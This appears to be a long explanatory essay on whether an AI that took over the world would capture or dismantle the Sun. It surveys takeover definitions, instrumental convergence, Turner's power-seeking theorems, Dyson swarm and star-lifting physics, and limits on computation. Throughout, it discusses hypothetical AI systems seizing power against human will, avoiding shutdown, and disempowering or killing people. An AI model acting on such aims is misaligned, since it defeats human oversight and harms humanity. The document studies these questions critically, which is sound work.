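# Would a misaligned AI that takes over the world turn the Sun and nearby stars into computers?

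## The question and the argument behind it

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that an AI that seized control of the world would build industry in space, capture most of the Sun's output or take the Sun apart, and send machines to do the same at other stars. In 1960, long before the current worry about AI, the physicist Freeman Dyson described a way to capture all of a star's energy. People who have thought about the question disagree on whether an AI would want to do any of this.

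Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI and its long-run prospects, gave the prediction a blunt form in *On eating the sun* (January 2025). She argues that advanced AI will repurpose at least half of the Sun's mass-energy, probably within 10,000 years, and she thinks 10,000 years is a conservative figure. (Mass counts as a form of energy in physics, by E = mc², hence the compound word.)

Her case starts from the Sun's location. It is eight light-minutes away and holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, while the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. Mass matters to her because of the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the limits on a computer with one kilogram of matter and one litre of space. The maximum number of calculations it can do per second rises in proportion to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. A similar limit holds for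 memory. Such a computer need not use up its energy as it works, because a machine that computes reversibly, without erasing information, can in principle avoid most of the usual waste heat. So on Taylor's account the Sun is more useful as material for building computers than as a source of power.

The motive for turning the Sun into computers arises when technology is improving very fast and more computation helps to improve it further. Taylor considers two ways the world might then be organised. If everyone coordinates well enough to act as a single agent, that agent might be wary of steps it couldn't undo, but she thinks it would dismantle the Sun anyway, since it could later convert the machines into something else. If several agents compete, more machines give an agent an advantage over the others, so any agent that held back would risk falling behind. She also thinks Earth's matter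 would probably supply enough computing power to work out how to dismantle the Sun. The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile or humans to have lost control of it.

David Matolcsi's objection in the discussion under *On eating the sun* was mostly about whether humans would or should dismantle the Sun, but he added that it is "not obvious at all" that a misaligned AI which took over the world would do it. He granted that such an AI is more likely to do it than humanity is, but he doubted that anyone could be confident that the first AI to take over would be a "linear utilitarian optimizer".

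The word "linear" is doing most of the work in that objection. An agent has linear utility if it values resources in proportion to their amount, so that twice as much is twice as good. Matolcsi's guess was that an industrial civilisation could put up a modest set of solar collectors, send probes to dismantle Alpha Centauri and other neighbouring stars, and lose at most a few years by leaving the Sun alone. Elsewhere in the thread he priced a year's delay at about a billionth of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. An AI with linear utility would count that as a billionth of everything it could ever have, and would dismantle a star to avoid the loss. An AI that stopped caring much about extra resources long before it ran out of galaxies would hardly notice. (On this picture the neighbouring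 stars may fare worse than the Sun does.)

The prediction does not strictly require linear utility, though. An AI that gains a little less from each new star than from the one before will still take the next one if doing so has no downside. Linear utility matters when there is a downside, such as a risk, the resources required or a competing aim, because it keeps the value of the next star high enough to outweigh it. Matolcsi's objection therefore combines two doubts, about whether the AI would keep wanting more at all and whether it would want more strongly enough to accept the downsides.

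### Takeover, misalignment and superintelligence

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Because this includes systems that are merely annoying, Holden Karnofsky asks a narrower question in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks how likely AI systems are to defeat all of humanity.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This definition excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where the world slowly becomes too complicated for humans to steer.

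Bales then distinguishes power-to, the capacity to get things done, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. The standard argument is that AI systems would seek power because money, technology and resources help with a wide range of goals. This argument is about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich while the patients get healthy. So the step from "AI systems become very powerful" to "humans lose power" needs further support, and Bales thinks the literature has neglected this step.

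Bales uses "domination" for AI systems holding illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for people losing the ability to build flourishing lives for themselves, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. From here on, "AI takeover" means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against the will of humans. This is closest to disenfranchisement, and it does not imply that anyone dies. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it.

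People usually trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, reproduces his definition. "Superintelligence" now means roughly the same thing, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Good added that such a machine could design still better machines, so human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

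An AI could take over the world with abilities well short of those needed to turn a star into computers. Bales points out that AI systems might succeed partly because there are many of them, and partly because humans had already given them control of armies and economies. After taking over, an AI would have time to improve itself or build successors, if it wanted to.

None of these definitions mentions the Sun, and neither do most of the better-known arguments about takeover. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets out one such argument, which goes from highly capable systems to power-seeking, then to permanent human disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Someone could accept every step and still have no view on what the AI would do with the Sun.

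### Light, matter or computers

People mean different things when they say that an AI would "eat the Sun". The most modest prediction is that the AI would collect most of the Sun's light, most likely with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The Sun itself would keep burning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes a prediction of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

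Taylor makes a stronger prediction, that the AI would take the Sun apart by some form of star lifting (removing matter from a star to store it, fuse it or build with it). Her definition of eating the Sun includes turning it into fuel and energy sources as well as computers, so her prediction would be correct even if the AI stored most of the Sun's hydrogen in tanks and fused it slowly over trillions of years.

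The strongest prediction is that most of the Sun's matter would end up as computers, or as computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. An AI would have to take the Sun apart to do this, but it might also take the Sun apart to use the material for something else. Even a good argument that an AI would collect sunlight does little by itself to support the claim about computers, because almost any large project uses energy but only some goals require a solar mass of computers.

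### Four premises

The argument for any of these predictions, given that a misaligned AI has taken over, comes down to four premises:

1. The AI could do it.
2. The energy and matter would serve its goals.
3. Its wants would not be met sooner, by some smaller amount of resources.
4. Nothing it values or fears would outweigh the gain.

If all four are true, an AI that chooses its actions because they promote its goals, which Bales calls "goal-driven", will turn the Sun and nearby stars into computers. The conclusion doesn't follow if any of the four is false. It is also uncertain whether future AI will be goal-driven.

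The first question is whether an AI could dismantle the Sun, because its wishes hardly matter if it couldn't. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in a comment on Taylor's essay that its "main load-bearing claim" was that a superintelligence would find some way to do this within 10,000 years, and that she had barely argued for it. He noted that the Sun is already consuming itself by fusion, but over billions of years, so the AI would have to work at least a million times faster. Ngo didn't think this was impossible, but he wanted physical reasons to be more confident in it.

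An AI might also be able to turn stars into computers but have no use for the material. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. It makes the second premise plausible for a wide range of goals, but it may not apply to all of them. For example, an AI that seized power only to stop anyone from building more machines would have little reason to fill the solar system with them.

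The third premise fails if the AI is easy to satisfy. Bales contrasts two goals that a stock-trading system might have. A system whose goal is to make money, with more always better and no limit on when or how, may never have enough, while one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute finishes in a minute. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that his own case rests on an "implicit lemma" that at least one superintelligence would pursue its goals hard enough to take all the sunlight, rather than every one of them using a few gigawatts and stopping. He argues that the lemma is true. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and regards the wider case for radical disempowerment as unsettled.

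Competition complicates this premise. In Taylor's scenario of rival agents, an AI with modest goals might still need a star's worth of machines to avoid losing to a more ambitious neighbour. Its "wants" therefore have to include security, though an AI whose takeover left it with no rivals has less reason to worry about that.

Finally, an AI might be able to use the Sun, have a purpose for it, never run out of uses, and still leave it alone. It might care somewhat about the people who like having a Sun. It might also fear being noticed. One of Taylor's commenters worried that a star that suddenly went dark would alert observers elsewhere, who could then "do something drastic". These reasons defeat the prediction only if they protect the Sun itself, since an AI that cared only about keeping humans alive could dismantle the Sun and light the Earth with lamps.

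A reader who finds each premise fairly likely may still be overconfident about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four premises has a probability of 0.8. If they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so someone fairly sure of every premise should think the prediction a little less likely than not. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example of assigning probabilities to the premises of a complete argument about AI catastrophe, and he warns that his probabilities are subjective and the claims imprecise.

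Multiplying four premises at 0.8 each gives 0.41, but that assumes the premises are independent, and they are not. An AI with linear utility is both harder to satisfy and less likely to give much weight to competing considerations, so the third and fourth premises tend to be true together. The chance that all four hold could be as high as 0.8, if they are always true or false together, or as low as 0.2, if no two are ever false together. Multiplying the probability of each premise given the earlier ones would avoid this problem, but those conditional probabilities are harder to guess. The 0.41 therefore only illustrates how confidence shrinks over several steps.

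### Why the answer matters

The most obvious reason the question matters is human survival. Yudkowsky argues that an AI collecting all the rest of the Sun's light would have no reason to let Earth's share through unless it cared about something on Earth that needs sunlight. He was replying to people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. By his figure, Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI would give up very little by sparing it. If he is right about what the AI would want and about its indifference, Earth would lose its sunlight.

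An AI's use for the stars and its reasons to kill people are less closely connected than they may seem. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists industrial expansion among the main ways a takeover could kill people: the AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. They could do that long before they used the Sun. It adds that AIs might kill people to make the takeover succeed or to hold on to power afterwards, which even an AI with very modest wants could do. Conversely, an AI that wanted the stars might spare people for even a slight reason, because killing them might gain it very little. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that the gain would be only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer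 50% than 99%.

The answer also affects what happens to the resources beyond Earth. If the AI's goals are modest, most stars will go unused, and some might remain available to whoever comes later. If its goals are effectively insatiable, it will decide what happens to nearly all the matter within reach. In either case, humans might live comfortably but never regain control of the future or most of its resources, a condition known as permanent disempowerment. How bad that would be depends partly on what the AI builds. Bales suggests asking whether its civilisation would be morally desirable, and whether morality is also insatiable, demanding vast resources whenever they are available. Someone who thinks it is will see a flourishing Earth in an AI-owned galaxy as a loss of almost everything, while someone who cares mainly about the people now alive may think the outcome could have been much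 worse.

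## What can be done with a star

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times what humanity uses. Dyson suggested in 1960 that a civilisation whose energy needs kept growing would surround its star with structures that caught most of the light. A solid shell would eventually collide with the star, because the star's gravity wouldn't hold it in place. A Dyson swarm avoids this, since each collector follows its own orbit. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, points out that the growing constellations of satellites around Earth are already a swarm of this kind in its earliest stage. He warns that in a swarm nobody maintains, collisions make debris, which causes more collisions until only dust remains. An AI could prevent this by steering the collectors, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it wanted the power.

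Estimates of how much material a swarm needs differ by a factor of about ten million. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a paper on looking for the remains of alien machines in lunar soil, puts Dyson's version at about the mass of Jupiter and the lightest possible version at about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, if the swarm is as far from the Sun as Earth is. The lower figure comes from the pressure of sunlight, which pushes on whatever it hits and weakens with distance at the same rate as the Sun's gravity. A flat sheet weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre would therefore hover at any distance from the Sun, and a lighter one would blow away.

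### Building a swarm out of Mercury

The best-known construction plan is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They wanted to know how easily aliens could have reached us, and used humanity as the test case. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day. The plan depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence. The second is that machines can take over any task that people can perform, including building more machines.

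The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and fire the material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to the mine, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight caught becomes usable energy, a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, half the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and putting it in orbit takes five years. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules.

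The finished swarm would contain half of Mercury's 3.3 × 10²³ kg, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit. That comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is plenty. They expect the real mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A rough calculation shows why the process is so fast. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts, of which about 300 megawatts goes into lifting material off the planet. In five years this lifts a little over five million tonnes, and the usable half makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Growing 700-fold every five years, the swarm gets from one square kilometre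 to the required 4 × 10¹⁶ in about six rounds.

The short build time depends on both exponential growth and machines that can process hundreds of times their own collectors' weight in a single round. A swarm that only doubled every five years would need about 55 doublings, or some 275 years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about who might end up controlling the solar system, is among the works that mistake the five years for the swarm's doubling time.

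That post's author also reworked the 2013 model. The new version takes material from asteroids instead of Mercury, adds the energy needed for refining, and tries shorter construction times and orbits closer to the Sun. It gave a range of 20 to 60 years. The author hasn't published the model and calls the range a subjective opinion, so the result only weakly supports the original figure.

Sandberg has also asked how fast construction could go if energy were the only limit. On his blog page *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, he supposes that each square metre of collector gathers *k* watts and that making another square metre takes *x* joules. The area *A* then grows according to

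dA/dt = (k/x) A,

which is exponential growth. With *k* at about 300 watts and *x* at about 40 megajoules, the area multiplies by 2.7 every 37 hours and the swarm is complete in 78 days. Sandberg doesn't expect this to happen in practice. Moving the material into place would take about a year, and he says that the decades in the 2013 paper reflect a deliberately slow transport system. He also looks at how quickly organisms and machines of different sizes copy themselves. Large ones are slower, and if the self-copying units were factories of 100 tonnes each, the job could take around four centuries.

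A human economy would be slower still, taking about 1,500 years at 2% annual growth to raise its energy use from today's level to the Sun's full output. An estimate of the build time therefore depends mostly on how fast the machines are assumed to copy themselves, and there is no working example to measure.

### The problem of heat

The 2013 plan doesn't account for waste heat. By the end, the collectors would be sending a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury, a small planet. Mirrors alone couldn't do this, because they can't make a target hotter than the surface the light came from. Converting the light into electricity and then into microwaves or laser beams avoids that limit, with some energy loss, but the equipment on Mercury would still have to get rid of its heat.

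*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, calculates that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin before it radiated energy away as fast as it arrived. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. The operators would therefore have to limit the power, which the blogger estimates would add decades to millennia. If the machinery wastes as much energy as it uses for lifting, dispersing Mercury would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

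This objection is strong against taking Mercury apart in 31 years but much weaker against building a swarm, which may not need much of Mercury. thequantummilkman suggests using thinner mirrors. At the hovering weight of about 0.8 grams per square metre, a full swarm at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3 × 10¹⁹ kg, or a ten-thousandth of the planet. Removing that much while keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would take a little over two years. The asteroid belt, at about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, has about seventy times the mass the swarm would need, and asteroids are spread out, so they cool more easily. These figures cover only the foil, and nobody knows how much the equipment that turns light into useful power would add.

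An AI would also have to develop the first self-copying mine before any of these timelines began. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI calls Armstrong and Sandberg's paper a striking example of exploratory engineering, but wants such studies to state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. In defence of the method, it cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. It acknowledges that it chose its examples to make the point, and that the method's record might look worse if failures were as easy to find as successes.

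More conventional engineering studies describe much smaller projects. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* proposes 5.5 billion satellites around Mars which, within fifty years of the start of construction, could generate as much power as humanity used in 2019. That is about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. Present plans, for data centres in orbit, are smaller still. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* treats cheap cooling as the most obvious physical obstacle, and finds only one rocket, SpaceX's Starship, on track to launch them cheaply and often enough.

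There is little reason to doubt that a superintelligence could catch most of the Sun's light. The claims about orbits, energy and raw material rest on established physics. The engineering estimate of decades relies on guessed inputs, but even a thousand years is very short compared with the life of a star.

### Travelling to other stars

The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title are how long a finished swarm would have to supply power to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds what it needs from local material, and eventually launches probes of its own. They put the replicator's weight at 30 grams, and note that an acorn, which weighs about a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns.

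A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would bring each probe up to speed, so the probe wouldn't have to carry fuel for the outward journey. It would still need a rocket to slow down, which would make up nearly all its weight. A probe carrying a 30-gram replicator at 80% of the speed of light would weigh 15 tonnes if it braked with nuclear fusion. With fission, it would weigh 35 tonnes and travel at half the speed of light. Sending two fusion probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would use the swarm's entire output for six hours.

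That result depends heavily on the replicator weighing 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a 1980 design that made cautious assumptions about technology and needed 500 years to copy itself. With replicators of that size, the time required rises from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale, as they note.

Nearby stars are far easier to reach than other galaxies. At half the speed of light, a probe would reach Proxima Centauri in eight and a half years. The kinetic energy of a 35-tonne probe at that speed is about the energy humanity used in ten months of 2019, and a complete swarm would collect that much in a few millionths of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that travel would take up most of the time needed to expand within a galaxy, and that two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

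The launcher would be hard to build. Even if it stretched from the Earth to the Sun, a probe leaving it at half the speed of light would have to withstand an acceleration of more than 9,000 times Earth's gravity. Dust is another difficulty, because at these speeds a speck can hit like a grenade, and there is much more dust inside the galaxy than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching the intergalactic probes directly from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggest staging points outside the densest regions. An AI heading for nearby stars could send its probes more slowly.

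Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), an article on a website about interstellar flight, raises a sharper objection to the comparison with acorns. It argues that life achieved replication by giving up precision and speed. Most offspring fail, the results vary, and the process had billions of years to develop. A self-copying probe must build a specific thing to specific tolerances within decades. On this view, acorns prove that self-replication is possible, but not that it can be fast and exact.

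It is a good objection to treating biology as a finished design, but it doesn't show that exact replication is impossible. Factories already make precise things quickly, though they can't yet make all of their own parts. An AI also wouldn't need a 30-gram factory. It could send a large one slowly, since the trip to a neighbouring star at 1% of the speed of light takes only about four centuries. Human engineers are still at an earlier stage. *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) describes a fleet of small probes that would gather into formation during flight and send data back to Earth by laser.

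### Taking the Sun apart

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes a method of star lifting in which a swarm focuses sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas moves fast enough to escape. The aim is to keep the Earth habitable by making the Sun lighter, so that it burns its fuel more slowly. Using about 1% of the Sun's output, the swarm would remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year. In Harry's simulation, the Sun has lost about 13% of its mass after 5.1 billion years, and the Earth stays in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

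At that rate it would take 40 billion years to remove the whole Sun, so an AI in a hurry would need a lot more energy. Lifting one kilogram from the surface to escape takes GM/R, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. (Harry's table of escape energies has a figure about ten times too low.) Each kilogram removed leaves a slightly weaker pull on the rest. Adding up all the layers, for a sphere of uniform density, gives the binding energy:

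3GM²/5R ≈ 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules.

The Sun takes about 19 million years to give off that much light. The real Sun is much denser at its centre, which makes it harder to take apart. Sandberg puts the energy needed at 6.87 × 10⁴¹ joules, or some 57 million years of sunlight. A commenter on Taylor's essay noted that about half of the required energy is already present as heat in the Sun's gas. If machines could use all of that heat, the remainder might fall to 28 million years of sunlight.

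Sunlight alone therefore can't take the Sun apart in anything close to Taylor's 10,000 years. But the Sun's hydrogen is also fuel. Fusing all of it into helium would release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules, nearly 4,000 times the binding energy of the uniform sphere and about 1,300 times Sandberg's figure. An AI could fuse some of the hydrogen it had lifted and use the energy to lift more. Even if half the energy were wasted, it would have to fuse only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, a little more than one Jupiter.

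Participants in the discussion under Taylor's essay disagreed on this point. One argued that if fusing a kilogram of hydrogen lifts more than a kilogram, the process grows exponentially, and its speed depends only on how many reactors the AI can build. Another agreed that exponential growth might make 10,000 years sound like enough, but pointed out that reactors melt and need particular materials, and that the Sun is very large. A third expected the logistics to take longer than 10,000 years even if an AI developed the technology quickly. The reply was that a superintelligence would surely find something in that time, which is the kind of assurance Ngo had complained about.

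Calculating the waste heat makes the disagreement more definite. The table below is based on the lower binding energy, for a uniform sphere, and on the assumption that each joule spent on lifting comes with another joule of waste heat. The last column gives the size of a spherical radiator that could shed that heat at 1,000 kelvin. One astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

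| Time taken to dismantle the Sun | Lifting power, in present solar outputs | Radius of radiator |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million years | 1 | 0.16 AU |
| 1 million years | 19 | 0.7 AU |
| 10,000 years | 1,900 | 7 AU |
| 100 years | 190,000 | 70 AU |

For a 10,000-year project, the radiator would reach beyond the orbit of Jupiter. The real Sun's higher binding energy would roughly triple the power required. Hotter radiators could be much smaller, because the heat given off by each square metre rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 3,000 kelvin, the radius would shrink ninefold. Taylor's prediction requires taking only half the Sun's mass, which would save about a third of the energy for a uniform sphere.

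The reactors are a bigger uncertainty than the radiators. One commenter imagined space reactors that each produce 10¹¹ watts and weigh 1,000 tonnes. On those figures, a fleet as powerful as the Sun would weigh about 1% as much as Mercury, while the fleet needed to finish in 10,000 years would weigh more than the Earth. There is enough material even for the larger fleet. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* estimates that the solar system contains roughly 2.8 × 10²⁸ kg of elements heavier than helium, nearly all of it inside the Sun. Lifting would bring these elements up along with the hydrogen.

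But nobody knows how to build such a reactor. Experimental reactors today use rare, heavy forms of hydrogen because ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly. Even at the centre of the Sun, a cubic metre of gas produces only a few hundred watts. For a different project, Harry sketches reactors that would avoid this problem. They would float deep in Jupiter's atmosphere, fuse helium into carbon, and then add hydrogen to the carbon. The design is speculative, and he needs it to supply only the light that reaches the Earth, not thousands of times the output of the Sun.

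Other suggestions in the thread included spinning the Sun until it came apart, scooping gas off it with magnetic fields, and sending a heavy body on a long orbit that dipped into the Sun and carried gas away. None of these methods avoids the basic difficulty of supplying enough energy to overcome the Sun's gravity.

Known physics doesn't rule out dismantling the Sun within 10,000 years, but no engineering study shows how to do it, and Taylor seems overconfident in calling the figure conservative. The broader prediction depends much less on this deadline. An AI that took ten million years, about 0.1% of the Sun's total lifetime, could do it with a few times the Sun's present power output.

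### What computers need

Whether an AI would prefer the Sun's light or its matter depends partly on what limits its computers. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's full output could power at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

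A cooler computer can erase more bits with the same energy. At 30 kelvin, a joule can erase ten times as many bits as at 300 kelvin, which is one reason to consider a cold swarm. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on a meeting about artificial intelligences the size of Dyson swarms or larger, notes that some authors have argued for very cold Dyson spheres. But cold surfaces radiate very little, so a cold sphere has to be much larger. A sphere radiating the Sun's full output needs a radius of about 1.7 AU at 300 kelvin and about 170 AU at 30 kelvin, which is 10,000 times the area.

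An AI that wanted to compute at low temperatures would therefore do better to use its energy slowly, which an ordinary star doesn't allow. The LessWrong writer SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues on these grounds that an AI planning billions of years ahead would remove hydrogen from the Sun to make it dimmer and longer-lived. Lighter stars last longer. By the rough rule he uses, which applies to stars heavier than the Sun, a star with half the Sun's mass gives off about an eleventh as much light and lasts nearly six times as long. His claim that almost any long-lived AI would do this is much less certain than the physics, because it assumes that the AI cares about the very distant future.

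Unlike Landauer's limit, which concerns the energy a computer uses up, Lloyd's limit depends on the energy it contains. It allows one kilogram of matter at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and the Sun about 10⁸¹. These are sound upper bounds, but no known design comes near them. In any ordinary computer, almost all the energy is in the mass of atomic nuclei and isn't used for computing. Lloyd's kilogram-sized computer reaches the limit only by turning its matter into radiation and particles at hundreds of millions of degrees.

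Taylor's case for using the Sun as building material doesn't need anything so extreme. Processors and memory are made of atoms, so an AI with more matter can have more of both. It would also need enough energy to run them all. Taylor relies on reversible computing here, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Real reversible machines would still make errors, and correcting errors erases bits. They would also lose energy to something like friction, which gets worse the faster they run.

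A simple model shows how computing capacity depends on matter and the power supplied by light. If the energy a reversible machine loses on each operation is proportional to its speed, a machine performing *f* operations a second uses power proportional to f². If *N* such machines share a total power *P*, each can run at a speed proportional to √(P/N), so together they perform a number of operations a second proportional to √(NP). Increasing either the matter or the power a hundredfold, with the other fixed, therefore gives ten times as much computing.

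An AI that wanted a lot of computing soon would start by collecting the Sun's light, because a swarm of collectors needs little material and begins to recover the energy used to build it within years. If the AI cared more about total computing over billions of years, it would have a reason to stop the Sun's fusion and save the hydrogen. At its present brightness, the Sun will give off about 6 × 10⁴³ joules over the next five billion years, only about a fifteenth of what its hydrogen could yield, and when it dies it will blow much of the remaining hydrogen into space. Hydrogen doesn't fuse steadily in a body with less than about 8% of the Sun's mass, so an AI could store the gas in smaller bodies and fuse it whenever it liked. This AI would probably build the swarm too, since it would need the power to start removing gas from the Sun. It could stop after building the swarm unless it had a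 use for more computing than the Sun's light could support.

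## Whether more resources serve almost any goal

The usual argument that an AI would have a use for the Sun's energy and matter is instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adding that such systems would also seek better technology.

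Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have any goal. If both are true, people may be able to guess what a superintelligence will collect even if they can't guess what it wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π. Bostrom thought that even this AI would often have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari video games, where avoiding death helps both an AI that is trying to finish the game and one that is only curious.

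### Useful, sought, and sought without limit

The idea that an AI would want the Sun's resources combines three claims: that resources are useful for most goals, that an agent with such a goal would seek them, and that it would go on seeking them without limit. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers the second claim from the first, which Gallow thinks is a mistake. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and which would only be delayed by stopping to gather resources.

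Another philosopher, David Thorstad, adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on AI systems pursuing enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish that they would.

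The question about the Sun arises after an AI has taken over the world. By then, the AI has already pursued power to the degree that Thorstad doubts, and any scruples it has about people didn't stop it. Acquiring more resources has also become easier, since people can no longer resist. But a takeover needs only the resources of one planet, so it gives little evidence about whether the AI would keep seeking more.

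Gallow anticipates the reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. He points out that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about its desires. He is right about downsides such as the delay to the milk. But the energy and material required depend mostly on physics, and a Dyson swarm recovers the energy used to build it within years. An agent with any long-term use for large amounts of energy could spare what it takes to build one.

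### What Turner's theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a game. Each state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values being there. They keep the possible moves between states fixed and ask which moves are best as the rewards change.

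An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose an asteroid is passing, and an AI can either capture it or lose it for good. If the AI captures the asteroid, it can make either a telescope or a computer out of it. Suppose also that the AI cares only about whether it ends up with no asteroid, a telescope, or a computer.

An AI could let an asteroid go, or capture it and use it to build either a telescope or a computer. If these three outcomes have rewards of 5, 2 and 1, in that order, the AI should let the asteroid go. If the telescope or the computer has the reward of 5 instead, the AI should capture the asteroid. There are six ways to assign the three rewards, and capture is best in four of them. The same holds for any three different numbers, so in this sense most goals favour capture. If the asteroid had 99 possible uses instead of two, capture would be best for 99% of goals.

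Turner and colleagues prove something similar for more complicated layouts. Roughly, suppose one move leads to a copy of every option that another move leads to, plus some further options. Then, whatever the starting rewards, more rearrangements of them favour the first move than the second. They mainly apply this result to shutdown. A system that is off stays in one state for ever, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will usually do better by avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, most possible scoring rules give the player a reason to stay alive, including rules that look nothing like the real one.

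They define an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect when it starts from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over goals. A reward that comes one step later is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the asteroid example, if each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the AI's power is 1/2 after letting the asteroid go and 2/3 after capturing it.

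More power isn't always worth having, even in these models. Turner and colleagues describe a case where one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first move is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals. An agent that cares only about its next reward (γ = 0) also has no reason to keep its options open.

The theorems also assume an agent that sees everything relevant and always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues warn that agents in real tasks usually lack some relevant information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would pile up resources at others' expense.

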